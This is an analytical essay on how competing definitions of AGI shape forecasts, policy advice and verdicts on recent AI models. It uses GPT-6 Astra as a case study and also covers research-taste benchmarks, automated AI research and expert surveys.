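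How early a government should take precautions depends on the costs. Suppose precautions cost $1 billion if they are unnecessary, and not having them when they are needed costs $20 billion. The government should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. A court deciding whether a company had triggered an AGI clause in a contract would want the claim to be at least more likely than not. Evidence strong enough to justify the precautions could therefore be too weak for the court.

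The choice of definition also seems to affect the advice that governments get. RAND has run a series of exercises that put participants in a situation like that of Amodei's imagined security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants face an acute national crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and discuss it with someone playing the National Security Advisor. In the 2024 exercises, according to Sarma and colleagues, policy recommendations varied dramatically with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. It is unclear how much of the variation came from the definitions, because someone who sets a higher bar will probably also expect more time. But if one official takes "AGI" to mean a better chatbot and another takes it to mean a country of geniuses, they will probably disagree about what to do even if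 they accept the same forecast.

AI companies mostly avoid the term "AGI" in their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework call for stricter protection when a model reaches particular dangerous capabilities, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sarma and colleagues explain that this is because such capabilities may come before AGI under any definition.

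This approach has two weaknesses. A list of known dangers may omit an unforeseen one, while a broad measure of ability could give some warning of it. The companies also write the thresholds themselves and decide when a model has crossed them. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI leaves the final decision to its leadership, advised by an internal safety group, while Anthropic publishes risk reports and a record of changes and hopes to add independent review.

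Buyers can also choose standards by purpose. *The next Turing tests*, an article in *Science* summarised by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, proposes judging AI systems by whether their strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, rather than by how close they are to human level. For example, a hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs to know which fractures it misses, even if the software can't write novels.

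The main danger in choosing a definition by purpose is that people can choose the one that suits them. A company might use a loose definition to tell investors that AGI has arrived and a strict one to tell regulators that it is far away. Aguilera Briones observes that the economic criterion can serve both audiences. Companies and forecasters can remedy this by publishing the definition and its purpose before they see the results, and by using the same definition with everyone making the same kind of decision.

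## One system judged by every definition: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, two executives announced that AGI had arrived without defining the term. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to AGI Society, he also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI, as Horne notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (2026).

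Three days later Jensen Huang, the CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe's head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". According to TechSpot, Huang had already announced AGI's arrival once that year. That time, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. The two announcements can't both date AGI's arrival correctly unless he meant different things by the term.

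Neither man named a test that Astra had passed. The Next Web thinks Brockman was relying on OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which is hardly a test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that "smarter" is hard to turn into anything measurable. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this almost blurry thing". He expected that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold.

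His colleagues gave different answers. About a week before the launch, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, and at about the same time its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80 per cent of the way there, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips. That incentive doesn't make the claim false, but it is a good reason to want evidence from someone else.

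Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Walsh and Johnson both doubted Brockman, but for largely unrelated reasons. Walsh applied the cognitive criterion, while Johnson criticised OpenAI's economic criterion for leaving out care, ethical judgement and other things that markets reward poorly.

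### What Astra can do

AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, published its comparison on 10 September. It set Astra's results beside tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, including Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For that game, and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers cannot account for, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Most of its evidence for Astra came from newer benchmarks:

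| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs done by typing commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions written by experts | 57.2% |
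| AutomationBench | Office workflows across several business applications | 41.4% |

The table has no human scores to put the tests on a common scale, so the 56-point gap between its top and bottom rows does not measure jaggedness. The bottom row does show that Astra failed more than half of the workflows it attempted.

The figures are also open to some doubt. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that five metrics changed within three days of the launch. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers and benchmark designers warn that Astra's record scores rely on heavily optimised prompts. If engineers have to find the right wording for each test, the score partly reflects their skill.

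Astra's work on tasks that no benchmark covers impressed some users. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access, found that it could work on one project for days, according to Huxiu. One result was a website where visitors can walk through the Library of Alexandria, read its scrolls and switch between historians' theories of its decline. The project combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling. Astra also seems better at stopping for input when it needs it. OpenAI asked Astra and an older model to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds with a question about which industry the person wanted to move into.

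Huxiu cautions that nearly all the positive examples came from OpenAI or from people with early access. Goertzel told Musser that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Astra's reliability matters as much as its best work. According to Huxiu's summary, Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Huxiu doesn't name the evaluator. METR publishes task lengths at the same two success rates, so it is a plausible source, but the numbers are unconfirmed.

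If they are right, they imply a great deal of unreliability on short tasks. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer. A curve of that kind through Huxiu's two points is:

odds of success = (720 / *t*)^0.59

Here *t* is the length of the task in minutes. The odds of success are even at 720 minutes and four to one, or 80 per cent, at 70 minutes. For a 90 per cent success rate the task could last only about 18 minutes, and for 99 per cent less than 20 seconds. The last figure is too far outside the range of the data to take literally. But an employer who needs a 90 per cent success rate would get much less out of Astra than "12 hours" suggests.

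### Ten tasks for AGI

Marcus had a test ready. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general:

- Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it.
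- Do much the same with a new novel.
- Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without inventing facts.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
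- Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
- Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
- Convert proofs from mathematical papers into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if the chance of eight successes is above about 91 per cent. A panel of judges will decide, and may allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work for each task.

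On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He still praised Astra for building explicit symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, an approach he had recommended for years. According to an unsigned summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, he credited Astra with one or two tasks a few days later, well short of eight.

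Of the bet's tasks, the best candidates are video games and proofs. Astra beat the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but those games are small and turn-based, and the bet covers almost any game. According to AGI Society, Astra also put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form. That is one proof, and the bet's clarified rules require 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

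Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The scoring supports this objection, because a system must do eight of the ten tasks, and three of the ten demand work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. The system must reach that level in at least one, which most intelligent people never do. A system that did eight tasks would have a strong claim to be general, but one that did four might have as good a claim as many people, so Astra's low count is weak evidence that it isn't general. Forrester also notes that Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* before he turned to the bet.

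### A verdict under each definition

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Fail | It does not build up experience over months, as people do |
| Nobel-level | Fail | It cannot be relied on to finish long tasks alone |
| Research automation | Fail | People still direct OpenAI's research and do much of it |
| Economic | Undecided | No result compares it with workers across most paid work |
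| Efficient learning | Undecided | It learns new games efficiently, but human skills are much broader |

**Cognitive.** Forrester writes that whatever Astra learns during a task "dies with the run". Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a model stores memories in its parameters or in a file of notes, as long as it learns from its user and adapts, and he was amazed at how well notes had worked. But the notes would have to do what human memory does, and Forrester finds that current models do not adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague does. One such gap is enough to fail Hassabis's definition, and so would be a lack of consistency or originality, both of which Hassabis himself complains about.

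Astra might still meet Legg's "minimal AGI", which requires only what people can typically do. Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old is a so far unconfirmed prediction that it would not.

Astra comes closest to Amodei's **Nobel-level** standard in mathematics. Besides its FrontierMath score, Fried reports that it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. It also set records on several tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, but high test scores are not discoveries. Nobody has shown that Astra can write extremely good novels, which the standard also requires.

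The list of fields is too vague to settle whether Astra meets Amodei's definition, but he also requires the system to complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. In October, the month after Astra's release, OpenAI's agents finished only 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. That figure covers all the agents OpenAI's researchers were using, not just Astra, and research may be harder to delegate than most work. Mollick's project shows that Astra can sometimes keep working for days. But Amodei compares the system to a smart employee, who would be expected to finish most full-day assignments without help.

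**Research automation.** Astra fails this definition most clearly, because applying the definition doesn't require deciding which abilities or fields to count. OpenAI has said that people are still central to its AI development, and its agents did very little of the high-level planning. Astra is still a step towards automated research. According to Fried, it was OpenAI's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

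**Economic.** Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settles on "proto-AGI", partly because the public evidence does not show that Astra is superior at most economically valuable work. The evidence does not rule this out either, because nobody has compared Astra with workers across a wide range of jobs. Astra's failures on AutomationBench suggest that it would do worse than workers at a lot of office work. If physical work also counts, Astra looks very unlikely to meet the definition, because it has no body.

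A fair test would choose jobs at random, weighted by the wages employers pay for them, give the same assignments to Astra and to experienced workers, and have judges grade the results without knowing who did each one. It would be expensive, but far cheaper than training Astra.

**Efficient learning.** Astra has its strongest case for being AGI under this definition. With software that preserved its reasoning, it learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people did. It would meet ARC Prize's definition if "any skill" meant any small puzzle game, but Walsh says the test measures only "a very specific part of AGI". Nobody has tested whether Astra could learn a trade from a few months of experience, as an apprentice does.

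Astra meets other definitions of AGI. Agüera y Arcas counts only breadth, so Astra qualifies under his definition, as did much weaker models in 2023. Forrester also considers Astra AGI, using criteria it published in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and it expected four stages, the lowest of which is "competent". Astra wrote its own Python libraries during ARC-AGI-3 games, which Forrester takes as proof that it can build tools. Forrester judges that Astra only just qualifies on learning and that collaboration is the weakest of the three.

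Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria a year in advance. But its lowest stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. This leaves out most of the generality required by the other definitions and all of the autonomy required by OpenAI's charter.

### Whether later models change the verdicts

Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. By the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 had come out. These models strengthen the case for AGI in some respects but don't change any of the five verdicts.

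On the cognitive criterion, Hassabis said in December, when all of these models were available, that consistency and originality were still missing. He had a commercial reason to say otherwise, since he runs the laboratory that made one of the models. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis makes Nobel-level skill in mathematics hard to deny, but it isn't evidence of the same skill in biology or writing. On research automation, OpenAI's figures end in October, and Anthropic's staff were still choosing the research questions.

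The newer models do best on efficient learning. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the original Astra in ARC Prize's standard setup, but Gemini 4 did not. Better scores on the same games don't settle whether the models meet that criterion. Nobody can judge a new model on the economic criterion until someone compares it with workers.

### Adding up the results of different models

Huang credited a single model, Astra, with AGI four days before AGI Society published its comparison. The society points out that much of OpenAI's most impressive evidence that month came from another model. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The society concludes that Astra does not necessarily have all the abilities shown across several systems.

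Some definitions are less strict about requiring a single model. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural, and Amodei allows powerful AI to consist of several models that interact. The number of models might not matter to customers either. If they can type any request into one box and software passes it to whichever model handles it best, they have one general assistant, just as a hospital can treat most illnesses although no single doctor can.

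Pooling results from several models can make them look more general than any of them is. If five models can each do only two of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks, with no overlap, their pooled score is ten out of ten. The five might also fail at a job that needs several abilities at once, such as writing a legal brief about a faulty proof, unless each could use the others' analysis. Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems for this reason, but they allow some tailoring to each task, since people also study before they write a screenplay.

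It seems fair to count several models as one system if they already work together and a tester can give them a task without first choosing the right model. The internal model that OpenAI used for mathematics would not count as part of Astra by this standard, because Astra's users had no access to it. It might be closer to AGI than Astra is, but outsiders cannot judge that because OpenAI has not published the model's other results.

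The same rule applies to failures. Huxiu's article on Astra describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. Astra had been out for only a week when the article appeared, so an earlier model must have made nearly all of those decisions. The losses are evidence about AI in mid-2026, but they don't count against Astra, just as the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count in its favor.

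Even with pooling, the claims made in September would not hold. OpenAI's figures on research tasks already combine all the agents its researchers used, and they still fall well short of automating research. Adding the internal model's mathematics results would raise a score that was already close to 100 per cent, but would not change the results on office workflows.

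## Whether automated AI research would bring the other abilities

GPT-6 Astra failed the three main criteria for different reasons. Suppose a later model did all of OpenAI's research by itself, and so met the automated research criterion but not the other two. If it soon produced successors that met those, all three criteria would be met at about the same time, and a forecaster's choice among them would hardly matter. If its successors were mainly better at AI research, the criteria could be met years apart.

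### The exchange at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis discussed this in January 2026, in a conversation the World Economic Forum transcribed as *The Day After AGI*. Amodei argued that models good at coding and AI research will help build the next model, which will speed up work on the one after it. He said some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced. He added that AI cannot so easily speed up other parts of the cycle, including chip manufacturing and model training. He thought that he and Hassabis gave different dates for AGI mainly because they disagreed about how fast AI would take over the coding in this cycle.

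The two men use "closing the loop" to mean AI systems building better AI systems without a human in the process. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the Forum and introduced the recording, used the phrase for any system that acts, observes the result and adapts. An agent that tries another card after a payment fails closes the loop in Larsen's sense without improving AI.

Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics were easier to automate, partly because their output can be verified. A computer can run a program's tests or check a formal proof by itself, but in natural science someone may have to make the compound or run the physics experiment to learn whether a prediction was right. He also repeated his point that posing a question is harder than answering it.

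Hassabis said it was unknown whether the loop could be fully closed. He thought it was possible, but said that in some of the messier fields "you may need AGI itself" to do it. Amodei expects automated research to lead to the rest of AGI, but in those fields the automated researchers may already need the abilities they were supposed to discover. Hassabis also counts working robots as part of AGI, and a robot that has to practise picking up real objects can't do so a thousand times faster just because its software runs faster.

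Events later in 2026 supported part of each argument. AI proved famous theorems, as Hassabis's point about checking would suggest, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. Neither result shows how far engineering and mathematics can go towards solving the natural sciences, which Hassabis called the theoretical question. AlphaFold gives some support to both sides. It can predict in minutes a protein shape that might take a laboratory months to work out, but it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had determined over half a century. In fields without such an archive, someone has to do the experiments first.

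### From automated coding to top-expert AI

The AI Futures Project's model quantifies a loop like Amodei's. The model runs from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Once AI does the coding, a company can set up experiments much faster, but its supply of chips to run them on is still limited. Further progress then depends increasingly on research taste, the judgement of which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The forecasters' median estimates imply that, because of better taste, a company's best researcher learns about four times as much from each experiment as its median researcher.

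When AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI can do all of the research. From then on, the AI researchers improve their own taste. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but each advance uses up some of the easier ideas. If the first effect is larger, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no new chips and no further gains in coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

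In the median case of December 2025, AI's research taste improved too slowly to stop progress from slowing, and each doubling of research speed took 20 per cent longer than the one before. But in 38 per cent of the simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17 per cent each took at most about 70 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, research would become 32 times as fast after five doublings, in about 45 months if each takes 20 per cent longer than the last, or about 17 months if each takes 30 per cent less time. A modest difference in how quickly AI acquires taste can therefore change the gap by more than two years.

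Several other things affect the gap, and the model includes only some of them:

| Factor | Effect on the gap | In the model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI already has good taste when it automates coding | Shorter | Yes |
| The company keeps adding chips | Shorter | Yes |
| AI speeds up the design and manufacture of chips | Shorter | No |
| Researchers switch to work that needs less computing power | Shorter | No |
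| Computing power for experiments is scarce | Longer | Yes |
| New ideas become harder to find | Longer | Yes |
| A company has to train a new model to benefit from better methods | Longer | Since August 2026 |
| Research has unforeseen steps that have to happen in sequence | Longer | No |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the training delay to the simulation, which made very fast progress less likely. Suppose a new AI model takes eight months of research followed by four months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 months to 4.8. Even if the research took no time, the total would be four months. Better methods can shorten training too, but a company may prefer to use the savings to train a larger model. Halstead took the earlier omission of the training delay as a warning that the simulation might lack other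 delays. In his own forecast, he therefore allows a 25 per cent chance that the step from Automated Coder to TED-AI takes at least six months, regardless of the simulation's result.

In December 2025, after adjusting for what the model left out, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three years. Superintelligence is a higher bar than TED-AI, so reaching TED-AI should take less time. Even Lifland, who took the loop very seriously, thought there was a 40 per cent chance that reaching superintelligence would take more than three years.

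Opinion has since moved towards faster progress. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably match the best human researchers during 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued for a slow takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds*, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause. These changes of mind are mostly about how fast the loop runs, and less about which abilities it would produce.

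The model can't settle that either, because it assumes that the other abilities keep pace. It mainly tracks how good AI is at AI research, then converts this into general ability by a method the AI Futures Project itself calls "very rough". Its working definition of TED-AI is also narrower than Hassabis's AGI. The system must be able to automate 95 per cent of American remote jobs after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. It could do that without controlling a robot, and those jobs might not require some rare but important ability.

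### Testing research taste

Taste matters a lot in the model, but tests published within a few months of each other in 2026 seem to have produced opposite results on how much of it AI already has.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. An earlier model had written the proposals, and ten safety researchers had scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60 per cent of 92 pairs of proposals, and the lowest-scoring model agreed on about 41 per cent. Baig and his co-authors estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 per cent.

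Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 95 per cent of attempts, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 per cent of the time. But the test keeps only the pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher, so the models did badly on the cases that people found clearest.

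Some of the models' errors came from misunderstanding the task. Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions told judges not to focus on how well it answered. Baig and colleagues found that models focused on this anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same question. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. The models were also swayed by something unrelated to research, since changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

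P-Zero Research, which studies AI's ability to do research, reached a much more favourable result. It found in preliminary results, which Halstead cited in August, that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. The full study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), followed in October. It gave models eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code every time, so a model could not score higher through better programming. Each run could use one chip for up to 40 hours.

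The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the comparison used the best human attempt on each task. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, and each of their runs cost about 30 times as much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the computing-time ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead over people might be small.

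On this measure, leading models' advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout. The two trends can differ because progress on a problem usually slows down. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours raising a score from 95 to 100, a model that reaches 100 in 20 hours and finishes at 105 is twice as efficient but only 5 per cent better.

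The choice between these measures greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence became about 19 months earlier. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that short tasks on one chip represent research at a leading company. The efficiency measure is right if a company mainly wants to reach known goals with fewer chips. If it needs results that its best people could not reach in any reasonable time, the slower trend in final scores seems more relevant.

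### Why the results are compatible

A model taking *TasteVal* can test an idea, see the score and drop the idea if it failed, whereas a judge in *TASTE* has to choose without testing anything. If only one in ten of a model's ideas is good, it has a 10 per cent chance of finding a good one by testing one idea, but a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one by testing 30. Running many experiments can therefore make up for poor judgement. It does so only partly in *TasteVal* because failed experiments use up the computing budget, although the models could think for as long as they liked within the 120-hour limit on each run.

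The studies also tested different parts of taste. *TastyBench*, an online post on measuring taste, separates strategic taste (choosing a worthwhile problem) from tactical taste (designing and interpreting experiments). In *TasteVal*, people had already chosen the problem, so the models needed only tactical taste. The proposals in *TASTE* differed in their research questions as well as their methods, so comparing them took some strategic and some tactical taste.

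*TASTE* also had no outcomes to check against, because nobody carried out the proposals. The answer counted as correct is whatever an experienced researcher preferred. A model could disagree because its judgement is worse, or because the researchers share a fashionable view that will look mistaken in five years. Worse judgement is the likelier explanation for now, since the model's answers change with the order of the proposals.

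If AI research consisted only of problems like those in *TasteVal*, it might soon be fully automated. But leading companies also have to choose between expensive research directions whose results arrive months later, and the evidence that AI can do this is much weaker. A member of the *TASTE* team, replying to a critic, doubted that training a model to do well on one test of hard-to-verify research would improve its performance on others. The researcher thought models would already be much stronger if that were easy.

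### From AI research to everything else

An automated laboratory can most easily improve what it can measure, so the abilities on Hassabis's list would probably arrive at different times. Consistency is easy to measure, because a laboratory can give a model the same problem in a thousand wordings and count the errors. Testing whether a model learns from months of experience takes longer, though a simulation could compress months of office correspondence into a few days. Originality is even harder to measure. Mathematicians took decades to find out how much would depend on the Riemann hypothesis, and a laboratory training a model to pose such questions would have no quick way to score the model's attempts.

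On this reasoning, AI research could be automated well before the cognitive criterion is met, and originality would be the main cause of the delay. Biology could delay the Nobel-level criterion for a different reason. A laboratory training a model to choose better experiments would have to wait for the results of each one.

Amodei's supporters could answer that no one has to train every ability separately, because practice on problems with checkable answers might improve reasoning in general, much as a physics degree can help someone who goes into finance. A little evidence supports this. Fable 5's score on *TASTE* rose from 48 per cent with little reasoning to 60 per cent with the most, so reasoning seems to help it with a question that has no checkable answer. But Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test that Baig and colleagues tried. Opus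 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the best models at ordinary agent tasks.

Tests on real work give a similar reason for caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but they show that a model can lead such an index without being good enough for a job at the organisation that publishes it.

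### What would settle the question

Researchers can start testing this before AI research is fully automated. They could test Anthropic's models from before and after October 2025, when METR found that their progress sped up, on judgement, laboratory planning and ordinary office work, using graders who don't know which model they are grading. If progress on these tests sped up about as much as it did in coding, faster AI research is producing broad ability. If progress continued at the old rate, faster AI research is so far mostly improving coding and mathematics.

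A better test of research judgement would be to carry out the *TASTE* proposals and see which lead to useful results. The 92 pairs involve only 50 proposals. If each took one person four months, the length of the Anthropic fellowship whose projects inspired them, all 50 would take about 17 years of labour, which a large AI company could afford. People would still have to judge usefulness, but from findings instead of plans.

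The most direct evidence would be an automated laboratory that produced one of the abilities Hassabis considers missing. At Davos he said that if self-improvement was not enough on its own, researchers would need to solve problems such as continual learning and world models. If automated researchers, without human ideas, built a model that learned a new job over several months and remembered it as well as a person does, that would strongly support Amodei's view, particularly if the same model also got better at choosing experiments in biology. If AI research instead ran without people for two years and its models still had to start each job afresh, Hassabis would have been right to treat continual learning as a separate problem.

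## How far the forecast moves when the definition changes

Hassabis and Amodei mean different things by AGI and also expect different things from automated research, so comparing their dates mixes the two disagreements. Comparing the same forecasters' dates for different events is more informative. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about "timelines", from the first system with a particular ability to the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

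### Definitions that include one another

If every system that meets definition B also meets definition A, B cannot be met before A. A consistent forecaster must therefore give A at least as high a probability as B of being met by any given date, and a median no later than B's. For example, Legg's full AGI includes his minimal AGI, so a consistent forecaster whose median for full AGI is 2030 must have a median of 2030 or earlier for minimal AGI.

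This rule puts some of the main criteria in order. If "all human cognitive abilities" includes those of the best AI researchers, as Hassabis's examples suggest, a system that met the cognitive criterion could also do AI research, so research automation can't come later. It doesn't determine whether the cognitive criterion or Amodei's Nobel-level criterion would be met first, because neither includes the other. Amodei also requires great speed and millions of copies, while Hassabis requires abilities outside the fields Amodei lists.

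The gap between forecast dates depends on how the abilities arrive. Suppose there are three, say long-term planning, continual learning and originality, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Of the eight equally likely outcomes, seven include at least one ability, four include at least two, and one includes all three. Forecasters with identical beliefs about the technology would therefore put the chance of AGI by then at 87.5 per cent if their definition required any one ability, 50 per cent if it required at least two, and 12.5 per cent if it required all three.

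The dates differ just as much. If each ability has its own fixed chance of arriving each month, starting in January 2027, the median arrival date is spring 2028 for the first ability, the end of 2030 for the second and early 2036 for the third. Changing only the definition therefore moves the median by nearly eight years.

That gap shrinks if the three abilities are correlated. Suppose there is some chance that all three depend on a single breakthrough, which has a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2030, and that otherwise they are independent as before. The table shows the probability of AGI by 2030 under each definition.

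| Chance that the abilities depend on one breakthrough | At least one | Two or more | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 68.8% | 50% | 31.3% |
| 80% | 57.5% | 50% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In this example, the figure in the first column is also the correlation between any two of the abilities. At 100 per cent, changing the definition does not move the forecast. The gap could be wider than in the top row if companies developed one ability at the expense of the others.

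The bottom row roughly matches the view that automating AI research will quickly lead to every other ability. The view that continual learning or robotics will need separate breakthroughs is closer to the top row, and anyone who holds it needs to know which definition a forecast uses.

### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

The largest published gap between forecasts for two definitions comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The median of the combined forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

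HLMI requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL applies the same standard to every occupation. Respondents to both questions are instructed to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would help explain a later date if the question included it.

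The researchers' combined forecast put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, although by the rule above it should not come later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one question or the other, so the difference between the forecasts doesn't mean that any individual researcher was inconsistent. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the FAOL group was more sceptical about AI to begin with, so the difference must come mainly from how people responded to the two questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be automated, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Somebody who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give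 a later date than somebody thinking about "tasks" in general.

Some of the gap may still reflect a difference in meaning. A respondent might think a surgeon's job includes taking responsibility for a patient but not count that as a task. The survey cannot separate this from the effect of the wording. But the wording matters even when the definition is the same. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the probability of HLMI by certain years, and others for the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. According to Sarma and colleagues, such differences in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

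The two forecasts are much closer at the early end. The researchers gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10 per cent chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 between the medians. For a government preparing for an early arrival, the choice of question matters less than the medians suggest.

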